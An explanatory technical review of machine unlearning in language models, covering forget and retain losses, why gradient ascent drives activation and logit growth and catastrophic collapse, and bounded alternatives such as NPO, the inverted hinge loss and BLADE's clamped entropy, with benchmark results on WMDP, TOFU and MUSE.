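# Keeping activation sizes stable when training language models to unlearn or suppress behaviours

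## What unlearning training does and what activation size means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some piece of knowledge or some behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The targets range from one person's private details to facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers usually do it by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a new objective. Part of that objective pushes the model away from what it has learned, and unlike training towards a target, this push may have no stopping point. The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can then grow well past their usual size, and the model may lose general ability along with the targeted behaviour.

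"Unlearning" can mean two different things. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples, such as the records of a user who has asked for deletion. It reserves "unlearning" for removing everything the examples represent, including cases that are not among them. Using a sample of papers to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology is unlearning in this sense, and it is hard to check because there is no complete list of what should be removed.

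### Forget loss, retain loss and the weight between them

An unlearning run starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which it should not change. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used research papers as the forget set for hazardous biology and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected biology texts to retain, but found that training worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, which did not restore what the model had just lost.

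Each set gets its own loss, a number that training lowers, and a weight α sets the balance between them:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

At each step, the training program runs a few texts from each set through the model and computes L. It then computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would change L, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) take 500 such steps, four texts at a time, and update only three of the model's layers.

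Retain losses are much alike. Some are the ordinary next-word loss on retain text. Others, like the one Li and colleagues use, measure the squared distance between the activations of the model in training and those of a frozen copy of the original model on the same input. (An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one word or piece of a word.) Forget losses vary far more. The simplest is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyses this version and applies the weight to the forget loss, which expresses the same trade-off. Other forget losses move activations towards a chosen vector or away from their original values.

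Dang and colleagues set α, the coefficient on the retain loss, to 1,200. This doesn't mean that retention outweighs forgetting a thousand to one, because the retain loss starts at exactly zero. The model in training and the frozen copy are identical at the first step, so the loss has an effect only after the weights have changed. It is also computed only on retain text, so it limits the size of activations on forget text only indirectly, through the weights that both kinds of text share.

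### Activations, logits and length

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In most current models a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write the step as

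$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer ℓ, Norm is a rescaling step, and $F_\ell$ stands for the layer's own computation: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small feedforward network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, as *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out for the Qwen models, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a final function (softmax) converts the logits to probabilities.

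The activation norm is the length of the activation vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It rises with depth because each layer adds a vector to the residual stream. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats these additions as unrelated and equal in size, so the length after n additions grows with the square root of n. Observed growth is often faster. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as exponential in several models, which implies that later layers add larger vectors than early ones. If the stream has length 100 at an early layer and grows by 5 per cent a layer, its length is about 430 thirty layers later. Over those layers, a vector of length 5 added at the start falls from a twentieth of the stream's length to little more than a hundredth.

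Activation sizes differ even more between models. Over the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines in three openly available model families, the mean norm grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Llama's norms are still the smallest, with those in GPT-J and Pythia between 4.8 and 20.1 times larger at each of these layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also finds a wide spread at the first layer, where norms are high in StarCoder and Pythia and lowest in OpenLLaMA. A vector of length 10 may therefore be very large for one model and negligible for another, so a method that uses a fixed length in its loss needs a new value for each model and layer.

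Activation size also varies between tokens in the same text. A few tokens, typically including the first, have massive activations, which are single entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. One such token can therefore account for most of the average norm over a whole prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the norm of these tokens first jumps at a particular layer. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral it keeps rising after that layer, while in Qwen3 it peaks sharply there.

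### What normalisation cancels and what it leaves

The Norm step exists to keep these lengths from disturbing the computation. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor, the gain. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction and kept the rescaling, and many current models use their version, RMSNorm:

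$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

Here d is the number of entries and $g_i$ is the gain. The RMS is the norm divided by √d, so doubling the vector doubles its RMS and the factors of 2 cancel. For example, if x = (3, 4, 0) and every gain is 1, the RMS is 2.89 and the output is (1.04, 1.39, 0). For (6, 8, 0), the RMS is 5.77 and the output is the same. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the geometric version, in which every output lies on a fixed ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains.

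From this it might seem that size cannot matter in a model that normalises. But the cancellation works only for growth along the direction the vector already has. Now add 50 to the third entry, which held nothing. The vector (3, 4, 50) has an RMS of 29.0, and its normalised form is (0.10, 0.14, 1.72). The first two entries have not changed in the stream at all, yet the next layer receives them at a tenth of their former strength. In general, adding a vector r at right angles to h reduces the share of h in the normalised result to

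$$\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2}}$$

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen vectors are nearly at right angles, so almost any large unrelated vector added to the stream has this effect. It also weakens everything else the stream held for that token, such as its grammar or the topic of the passage, by the same factor as the dangerous fact.

Even just doubling the stream's length weakens the effect of later layers. The next layer receives the same normalised input and computes the same output, but adds it to a stream that is twice as long, so that output has half the relative effect. If the stream is a hundred times longer, the remaining layers can hardly change it.

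This also affects training, because the gradient that passes back through the normalisation is proportional to 1/RMS. McClendon and colleagues checked this by removing large entries one at a time, and found that the product of gradient size and RMS stayed nearly constant. Removing the largest entry changed the RMS by only about 5 per cent, so the check covers a narrow range, but the relation also follows from the formula. If an activation grows very large early in an unlearning run, any loss computed in later layers will then correct it more weakly.

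### What can grow, and why

An unlearning run that "explodes" may have growing logits, weights or activations, and limiting one of these does not automatically limit the others. In a model of this kind, the final normalisation caps the length of the vector that goes into the output matrix, so the logits can grow without limit only if the output matrix or the last gains also grow. Garg and colleagues derive unlimited logits for gradient ascent, but in a plain feedforward network. Activations in the middle of the network have no such cap, since nothing normalises the residual stream itself. They can also grow a lot without large changes in the weights. A normalised vector with 4,096 entries and gains of 1 has length 64, so a change of size 1 in a matrix that multiplies it moves the matrix's output by 64 if the change lines up with the vector.

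One cause of growth is a loss with no lower bound. Suppose the loss is −x, where x is the quantity that training pushes up. The slope is −1 everywhere, so with a learning rate of 0.1 every step adds 0.1 to x, however large x already is, and a thousand steps add 100. Reversing the sign of the ordinary training loss also produces a loss with no lower bound, and *LUME* (2025), a benchmark paper on unlearning, lists this as the method's main drawback.

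The other cause is a loss that doesn't penalize size. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along its original direction, which training leaves alone, and a perpendicular component x, which training may change. Let the loss be the cosine similarity between the activation and its original direction, 1/√(1 + x²). This loss can't go below zero, but it keeps falling as x grows, from 0.71 at x = 1 to 0.10 at x = 10 and 0.01 at x = 100, even though the original component hasn't changed. A lower bound on the loss would fix the first example, but this loss already has one and x still grows, so the fix has to involve the activation's size.

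The value of x grows at different speeds in the two examples. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, a thousand steps take x from 1 to only about 6.5 in the cosine case, because the slope flattens as x grows. Dang and colleagues, however, train with AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. McClendon and colleagues note that this can amplify a small but persistent gradient by orders of magnitude, so the flattening slope limits growth less in practice than the cosine example suggests.

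### How researchers measure the result

Studies of hazardous knowledge mostly use two multiple-choice tests, WMDP and MMLU. WMDP, by Li and colleagues, has about four thousand expert-written questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. MMLU tests general knowledge across dozens of subjects. A good result lowers WMDP accuracy to close to 25 per cent without changing MMLU accuracy. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, scored 65.5 per cent on the biology part of WMDP and 58.5 on MMLU when Li and colleagues tested it, and 63.7 and 58.1 when Dang and colleagues did, so a difference of a point or two between papers means little.

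Both tests can mislead. After Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, average MMLU accuracy held up, but accuracy on virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget set, fell sharply. A WMDP score at chance can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its activations are so badly damaged on every biology question that it can only guess.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts to avoid the question of what a model knew beforehand. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. The forget set contains everything the model ever saw about those authors, so unlearning and untraining are the same here, and a model fine-tuned only on the other authors provides an exact reference.

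Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forget question, it divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the two models' ratios, and its p-value is the score. A score above 0.05, the usual threshold, means the test found no significant difference between the models. This is weaker evidence that the models match when the test covers only two authors, and so 40 questions, than when it covers 400 questions.

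TOFU's other score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results on retained authors, real authors and world facts. A single very low result lowers a harmonic mean far more than an ordinary average. For example, eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.08 but an ordinary average of 0.80. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses both scores.

Disruption is a more sensitive measure of general damage than test accuracy. It is usually the rise in next-word loss on ordinary text. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, stop their method once the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1 per cent, such as from 2.500 to 2.5025. A change that small would barely affect accuracy scores.

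Researchers use relearning tests to distinguish knowledge that has been removed from knowledge that the model no longer shows, which none of these scores can do. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) train a model to unlearn a set of mutually independent facts, fine-tune it again on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if accuracy on the held-out facts recovers, the information was still in the weights after unlearning. Their recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

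Other studies count the training steps it takes for the lost ability to return. Deeb and Roger object that this number means little without a baseline, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) supplies one by running the same relearning on a model trained from the start without the data. *RepSelect* (2026) instead measures the probability of each token in the correct answer after the attack. Reductions in these probabilities compound, so if each token's probability falls by 13 per cent, a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1 per cent of its original probability.

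## Gradient ascent on the forget set

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the token y that actually comes next. Gradient ascent computes the same loss on the forget set but changes the weights to raise it, which lowers $p_y$. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rationale that training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it should roughly undo that training. But the loss was finite before the original training, and nothing in the objective stops ascent when the loss returns to that value.

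### A push that never fades

In terms of the logits z, the loss and its gradient are

$$L = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y, \qquad \nabla_z L = p - e_y$$

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$, the one-hot target, has a 1 at the entry for y and 0 elsewhere. Descent moves p towards $e_y$, so the gradient shrinks to zero. Ascent moves $p_y$ towards 0, where the entry for y is −1 and the other entries add up to 1. The gradient's length is then at least 1, however the remaining probability is spread. It reaches √2 in the case that Garg and colleagues analyse, where one wrong token takes all of it.

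The push is also weakest when it would be most useful. When the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, the token's entry in the gradient is −0.01. By the time the probability falls to 0.01, the entry is −0.99, so ascent pushes 99 times harder on a token the model has already stopped predicting.

A model with only two tokens makes the growth easy to follow. Let p be the probability of the token to forget, and let g be the other token's logit minus this one's. Ascent lowers one logit at rate 1 − p and raises the other at the same rate, so

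$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2(1-p) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose p starts at 0.99 and training adjusts the logits directly with a learning rate of 0.1. Bringing p down to one half takes about 515 steps. Another 55 steps bring the gap to 10, where p is about 0.00005 and the token is gone for practical purposes. From then on the gap grows by 0.2 at every step, or 20 every hundred steps, for as long as the run lasts. (AdamW would shorten the slow start.)

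Descent on cross-entropy has no finite resting point either, because p never reaches 1, but it widens the gap between tokens much more slowly than ascent does. Starting from even odds, 10,000 steps of descent open a gap of 7.6 in favour of the right token, while the same number of ascent steps open a gap of about 2,000 against it. Zhang and colleagues prove the same linear growth under ascent for the weights of a logistic regression model, provided that the forget examples are nearly at right angles to one another and there are no more of them than input dimensions. Their loss, NPO, slows this to logarithmic growth.

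### From logits to weights

Garg and colleagues prove two results about where the growth ends up in a plain feedforward network (an MLP) under gradient ascent. By their Lemma 3.1, if the loss goes to infinity, so does the length of the logit vector. The proof uses the margin m, the largest amount by which any wrong token's logit exceeds the right one's. With C possible tokens,

$$m \le L \le \log(1 + C e^m)$$

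so the loss can go to infinity only if the margin does, and that requires at least one unbounded logit. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for example, a loss of 20 means that the leading wrong token is ahead by somewhere between 8 and 20.

Theorem 3.1 starts from diverging logits. They are the product of the last weight matrix and the activations that enter it, $z = W_L a_{L-1}$, which gives

$$\lVert z \rVert \le \lVert W_L \rVert \, \lVert a_{L-1} \rVert$$

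If the activations stay bounded, $W_L$ must therefore grow without limit. If they don't, the gradient of $W_L$ is unbounded too, because its size is the length of $p - e_y$, which ascent keeps away from zero, times the length of $a_{L-1}$. The gradient will then exceed any given size at some later step, though it may be small in between.

Neither result shows that the loss does diverge, or how fast. Both cover pure ascent, without a retain loss, in a network with no attention, residual stream or normalisation. A further theorem extends the growth to gradients in earlier layers, but its proof has a gap. The proof multiplies the growing $W_L$ by a factor that is assumed only to be positive, so the product need not grow if that factor shrinks fast enough.

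In a transformer, the final normalisation determines which half of Theorem 3.1 applies. It keeps the last activations bounded unless its gains grow, so the logits can diverge only if the output matrix or the gains grow. If both are frozen during training, as they are when the trainable adapters sit only in the layers below, the loss can't diverge. The margin is then at most the maximum length of the normalised vector times the distance between two rows of the output matrix. For a vector with 4,096 entries, gains of 1 and rows a distance of 1 apart, that limit is 64. This is little protection, since a margin of 64 already puts the right token's probability below $10^{-27}$.

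The normalisation doesn't limit the residual stream that enters it, either. Changing the stream's length at that point doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to the stream, and a perpendicular step of any size makes the stream longer. But training changes the stream only indirectly, through weights that many tokens share, so the stream may tend to grow, but we can't tell from this how fast.

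### Catastrophic collapse

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat with the TOFU benchmark of fictitious authors and named the result "catastrophic collapse". General utility quickly dropped to zero and the model began to produce gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell as well. When the task was to remove two authors, it peaked at the sixth step.

Too much forgetting lowers the forget quality score because the score measures resemblance to a model never trained on the forget set, and such a model still gives ordinary probabilities to plausible answers. Gradient ascent comes close to that state and then moves past it. Stopping early can catch the peak in the score, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak occurs. On a real forget set, a developer would also lack the retrained reference model needed to detect it.

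The damage varies greatly with the task and the model. In the published baselines that Garg and colleagues collect for Phi-1.5, ascent on two authors has little effect, and the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones on the forget set is still 0.96. The overlap falls to 0.61 with ten authors and to 0.01 with twenty, but with twenty the overlap on retained authors is also 0.01 and utility is zero. This happens even though, according to Garg and colleagues, those baselines rely on early stopping.

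On another task, removing memorised passages from GPT-Neo, ascent raises the 125-million-parameter model's perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of its average loss) from 17.8 to 577.8. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity rises only from 11.5 to 15.8, reasoning accuracy barely changes, and the score for extracting the passages falls from 67.6 to 1.9. Ascent can therefore work reasonably well if it stops in time.

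Gradient ascent still fails on newer models if it isn't stopped in time. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had already gone through another unlearning method. Within roughly ten steps, the loss on retained text was in the hundreds. Uniform guessing over Llama 3's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.8 per token, so if the reported figure is a per-token average, as is usual, the model had become confidently wrong about text it was supposed to retain. This happened even though Llama normalises its final activations.

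Gradient ascent harms performance on retained text because it lowers a token's probability by changing any weights that affect it, including weights that retained text depends on. A progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, found that training a model to unlearn that the capital of France is Paris also makes it unlearn that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75 per cent as strongly. The report tentatively suggests that the model mostly unlearns the meaning of the word "capital".

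### Adding a retain loss

Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set. In the notation of a forget loss plus α times a retain loss, it minimises

$$\log p_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The second term helps by opposing changes that make retained text less likely. With it, utility in the Phi-1.5 baselines with twenty authors is 0.36 instead of zero, and perplexity for the smallest GPT-Neo ends at 54.2 instead of 577.8.

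But the first term can fall forever, whereas the retain loss can't fall below zero. Suppose α is 1 and a change in the weights raises the loss on forget text from 10 to 1,000 while adding 5 to the retain loss. The combined objective improves by 985, although a rise of 5 in next-token loss would ruin the model. A larger α makes the improvement from such a change smaller. It creates a lower bound only if every extra unit of forget loss adds at least 1/α units to the retain loss, however far the run goes, which isn't guaranteed.

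Yin and colleagues make a similar point about gradients. Training can settle only where the gradients from the forget and retain sets cancel. As the forget probability approaches zero, the forget gradient stays roughly the same size, so the two may cancel at an extremely low probability, or not at all. Their tests of gradient difference on TOFU gave mixed results. At the point in each answer where the model was least certain, they subtracted the log-probability of the most likely alternative token from that of the correct one. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models ended at −2.33 and −1.55, above the −4.01 and −4.17 of models that never saw the forgotten authors. The 8-billion-parameter model ended at −5.42, below the −4.93 of its counterpart that never saw them, and had lost almost all ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts.

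Adding a retain loss does not stop the growth. Garg and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Phi-1.5 by gradient difference for 1,000 steps, and the gradients in the feedforward layers reached about 100,000. The norms they tracked in those layers rose to 280 times their starting values. Gradient norms in the attention layers stayed smaller, rising from 15 to 850. Their bounded sine adapter is meant to prevent this growth. Zhang and colleagues also saw collapse with a retain loss, both on TOFU and in a small synthetic classification task.

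*UNO* (2025) includes an attempt to make an image generator trained on handwritten digits forget the digit 1. After 49 steps, gradient ascent, with or without descent, had removed the 1s along with every other digit.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) show in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the losses on related forget and retain sets can't change independently. This limits the benefit of choosing retain text closer to the forget set so that damage shows up in the retain loss sooner. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on any unseen data. Driving the forget loss higher than that damages performance on unseen data too. In logistic regression, they find that correlation between the two sets can make ascent on the forget set, combined with descent on the retain set, move the model steadily away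 from the retrained model. The result can even be further from the retrained model than the original model was.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a simpler precaution, taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. In the two-token example, reaching any given gap with a tenth of the step size takes ten times as many steps. That gives training on the retain set more time to repair damage, but the gap still grows linearly.

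### A single step of the right size

Gradient ascent can also unlearn provably well, if it stops after one step. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, show this for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. They rely on a known property of such models: long training brings the direction of the weights close to a solution that separates the two classes by the widest margin. More exactly, the weights nearly satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for that problem. For a linear model, this makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training examples,

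$$w \approx \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where $y_i$ is the label, +1 or −1. The gradient of the loss on example l is a multiple of $y_l x_l$, so an ascent step with the right learning rate subtracts exactly $\lambda_l y_l x_l$. What remains is a sum over the other examples, much like the one that training without example l would have produced.

For this to work, removing one term must hardly change the model's output on the other examples, so the proof assumes that the examples are nearly at right angles. In the two-layer case, with m examples and n hidden units, no inner product between two examples may exceed ε/(4mn), where ε is at most 0.01. For 10 examples and 100 units, the limit is 0.0000025. Random vectors of length 1 typically meet this limit only in more than a hundred billion dimensions, and passages of text on one subject far exceed it. The paper's experiment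 uses ten points in 1,000 dimensions, and step sizes far from the prescribed one give clearly worse results there.

Melamed and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the unlearned weights have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 82ε/m with a near-solution for the remaining data. For ten examples and ε = 0.01, that threshold is 0.918. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the weights, which is enough in these networks because doubling the trained weights doubles every output and changes no classification. They extend the proof to forgetting several examples at once, each with its own step size. They also prove that, in a synthetic task with two clusters of points, the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly with high probability.

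The proof is compatible with catastrophic collapse. In the linear case, the prescribed step reduces the forgotten example's margin from about 1 to about 0, where the logistic loss is nearly twice as steep. A second step at the same learning rate would therefore subtract nearly twice as much as the first and give the example a negative weight, which would push the model's predictions away from the example's own label. The early peak that Zhang and colleagues saw on TOFU is consistent with this.

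### Negative rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also makes some outputs less likely. Its simplest form, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction $R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$, where τ is an output, π(τ) its probability under the model and R(τ) its reward. If τ comes from a fixed forget set and the reward is −1, this is exactly gradient ascent on cross-entropy. Commenters on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* point this out, and compare gradient difference to reinforcement learning in general.

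The match depends on where the outputs come from. When the model generates them itself, it produces a bad output less often as that output's probability falls, so the average push is π(τ) times as strong. In the two-token example, the gap then grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does, instead of 2(1 − p). If the other token earns a reward of 0, the average reward is −p. Training raises this average, but it can't exceed 0, whereas the loss that gradient ascent raises has no upper limit.

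The problem returns when the outputs come from a fixed source. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that negative rewards on such data produce an unbounded term, which drives logits towards minus infinity and eventually makes the model degenerate. Early stopping, subtracting a baseline from the reward, and penalising distance from the source of the data all limit this effect, but according to the paper they do so by wholly or partly ignoring the negative examples, which also limits what the model can learn from them.

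In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones. The chance of solving a problem in at least one of k attempts rose for every k up to 256, often matching or beating standard methods that also reward right answers. Their analysis of the gradient suggests that this works because the penalty moves probability from wrong answers to others that were already likely under the model, which include the right answer on problems it can sometimes solve. A forget set has no equivalent right answer to receive that probability.

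Three papers from 2026 describe when the method breaks down. *R³L* attributes instability to batches dominated by failures, where correct answers are too rare to attract the probability taken from the failures, so it spreads over the whole vocabulary. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that when good and bad outputs have similar gradients and the bad ones dominate, every output becomes less likely, including the correct ones. This resembles the damage that ascent does to retained text. *Don't Let Gains FADE* finds that too much emphasis on suppressing failures collapses the weight updates onto a single direction, while too much emphasis on successes makes the model's outputs lose their variety.

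*RIFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on both good and bad samples, replaces log u with u − 1 in the loss for bad samples, where u is the sample's probability. According to its analysis, gradients become less stable as training suppresses a bad sample more strongly, because the slope of log u is 1/u. The replacement has a slope of 1 everywhere and can't fall below −1. For a single token, the gradient on the logit becomes u(1 − u), which fades as the token becomes less likely. Penalising a model's own outputs gives the same gradient on average.

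## Output losses whose push fades or stops

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. Some later losses instead weaken the push as the forget answer becomes less likely, and others switch it off at a threshold. All of these later losses depend only on the model's output probabilities, which are computed after the final normalisation, so they stay the same if the residual stream entering that normalisation becomes ten times longer without changing direction.

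### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) adapts a method for training models on human preferences. That method, Direct Preference Optimization, takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget example as a rejected answer with no preferred partner and drop the missing term, which leaves

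$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, divided by the probability that the frozen original model gives it. The setting β, which is greater than zero, controls how soon the push fades. The gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by

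$$W = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the first step r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO is identical to ascent. After that, the factor depends heavily on β:

| Probability compared with the original | W for β = 1 | W for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| A hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |

As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 everywhere and NPO becomes plain ascent. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses β = 0.1 when comparing NPO with its own method, and at that value W hardly weakens the push for a single token. But r compares the probabilities of whole answers, which are the products of their tokens' probabilities. If each of twenty tokens falls to a tenth of its original probability, r is $10^{-20}$ and W is 0.02 even with β = 0.1. The same W applies to every token in the answer, so a few heavily suppressed tokens weaken the push on all the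 others.

NPO still diverges, because its loss reaches its lower bound of zero only when the answer's probability is zero, which takes an infinite gap between logits. In the earlier two-token example, with the forget token starting at a probability of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 steps of ascent put the other token's logit about 1,900 ahead. NPO puts it about 8 ahead with β = 1 and about 59 ahead with β = 0.1. From there, running NPO ten times as long adds only about 2.3/β to the gap. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence may be unavoidable in unlearning, and they object to ascent mainly because it diverges so quickly.

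These figures are for plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues use AdamW, which rescales gradients and so restores much of the push when it fades evenly across the forget set. The fading still matters with a retain loss, because the retain gradient makes up a growing share of each update. In their TOFU tests of forgetting twenty authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

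Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, much as a model never trained on the author would. They removed 50 per cent of the authors with a retain weight of 5, and 90 per cent with a weight of 12. In both cases, forget quality stayed above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. These runs lasted ten epochs with a falling learning rate, so they give little evidence about longer training.

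W scales an example's gradient by the same amount in every layer. This can slow the growth of activations, but it doesn't limit their size or shrink activations that have already grown.

### The inverted hinge loss

Cha, Cho and colleagues proposed the inverted hinge loss in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2025). It uses probabilities directly instead of their logarithms:

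$$L_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_y - \max_{v \ne y} p_v$$

The loss always lies between 0 and 2. Lowering it makes the forget token y less likely and its strongest competitor, c, more likely. The slopes on their two logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y(1 - p_y + p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = -p_c(1 + p_y - p_c)$$

The first slope goes to zero with the forget token's probability, but the second doesn't. If the forget token's probability is near zero and the competitor's is 0.4, the slope on the competitor's logit is still −0.24. Training therefore keeps raising that logit, and the model tends to become almost certain of one wrong answer. The loss has no stationary point at finite logits either. In the two-token example, the gap grows to about 8 in 10,000 steps, much like NPO with β = 1. As with NPO, the bound on the loss doesn't limit the length of the activations.

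### Clamped entropy

BLADE, published in August 2026, uses a forget loss that can reach its minimum. The loss is based on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For N tokens of forget text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\right)$$

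with τ between 0 and 1. It can't go below zero or above τ log V. With the paper's setting of τ = 0.7 and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3, the upper bound is about 8.2. That is the entropy of an even choice among some 3,800 tokens. Once the model is this uncertain at some position in the text, the gradient there is exactly zero. Finite logits are enough to get there, since a flat distribution needs smaller differences between logits than a confident one.

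Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also bound the gradient for each token:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell_t \rVert \le (2B_z + \log V)\,G$$

The proof assumes that no logit exceeds $B_z$ in size and that the logits change with the weights at a rate of at most G. The bound on logit size is a significant assumption, because unstable unlearning can break it. The paper justifies this bound by citing layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But normalisation bounds the logits only while the output matrix and the final gains stay bounded, and the largest number a computer can store is far too large to be a useful limit.

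The proof does not need this assumption. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to logit v is $-p_v(H + \log p_v)$, and $p \log^2 p$ never exceeds 0.55 for a probability p, so the gradient with respect to the logits has norm at most log V + 0.74, however large the logits are. The assumption about G is harder to remove because G depends on the weights and activations inside the network. Low-rank adapters do not guarantee it, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say they satisfy it naturally. Low rank restricts the directions of an update but not its size. An adapter is a product of two matrices, and the effect of changing one grows with the size of the other.

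BLADE protects retained knowledge in two other ways. Before each forget step, it takes three ordinary training steps on retain text to repair earlier damage. The forget step also includes a penalty that grows when the retain loss exceeds a budget. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and later falls a tenth as fast. The paper tests each part on MUSE, a benchmark in which Llama-2-7B is trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The scores below come from a single random seed. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

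| Version | Knowledge of the books | Verbatim recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 |
| Entropy without the clamp | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.604 |
| All weights trained, no adapters | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 |
| No penalty on the retain loss | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| Gradient ascent as forget loss | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| NPO as forget loss | 0.457 | 0.997 | 0.662 |

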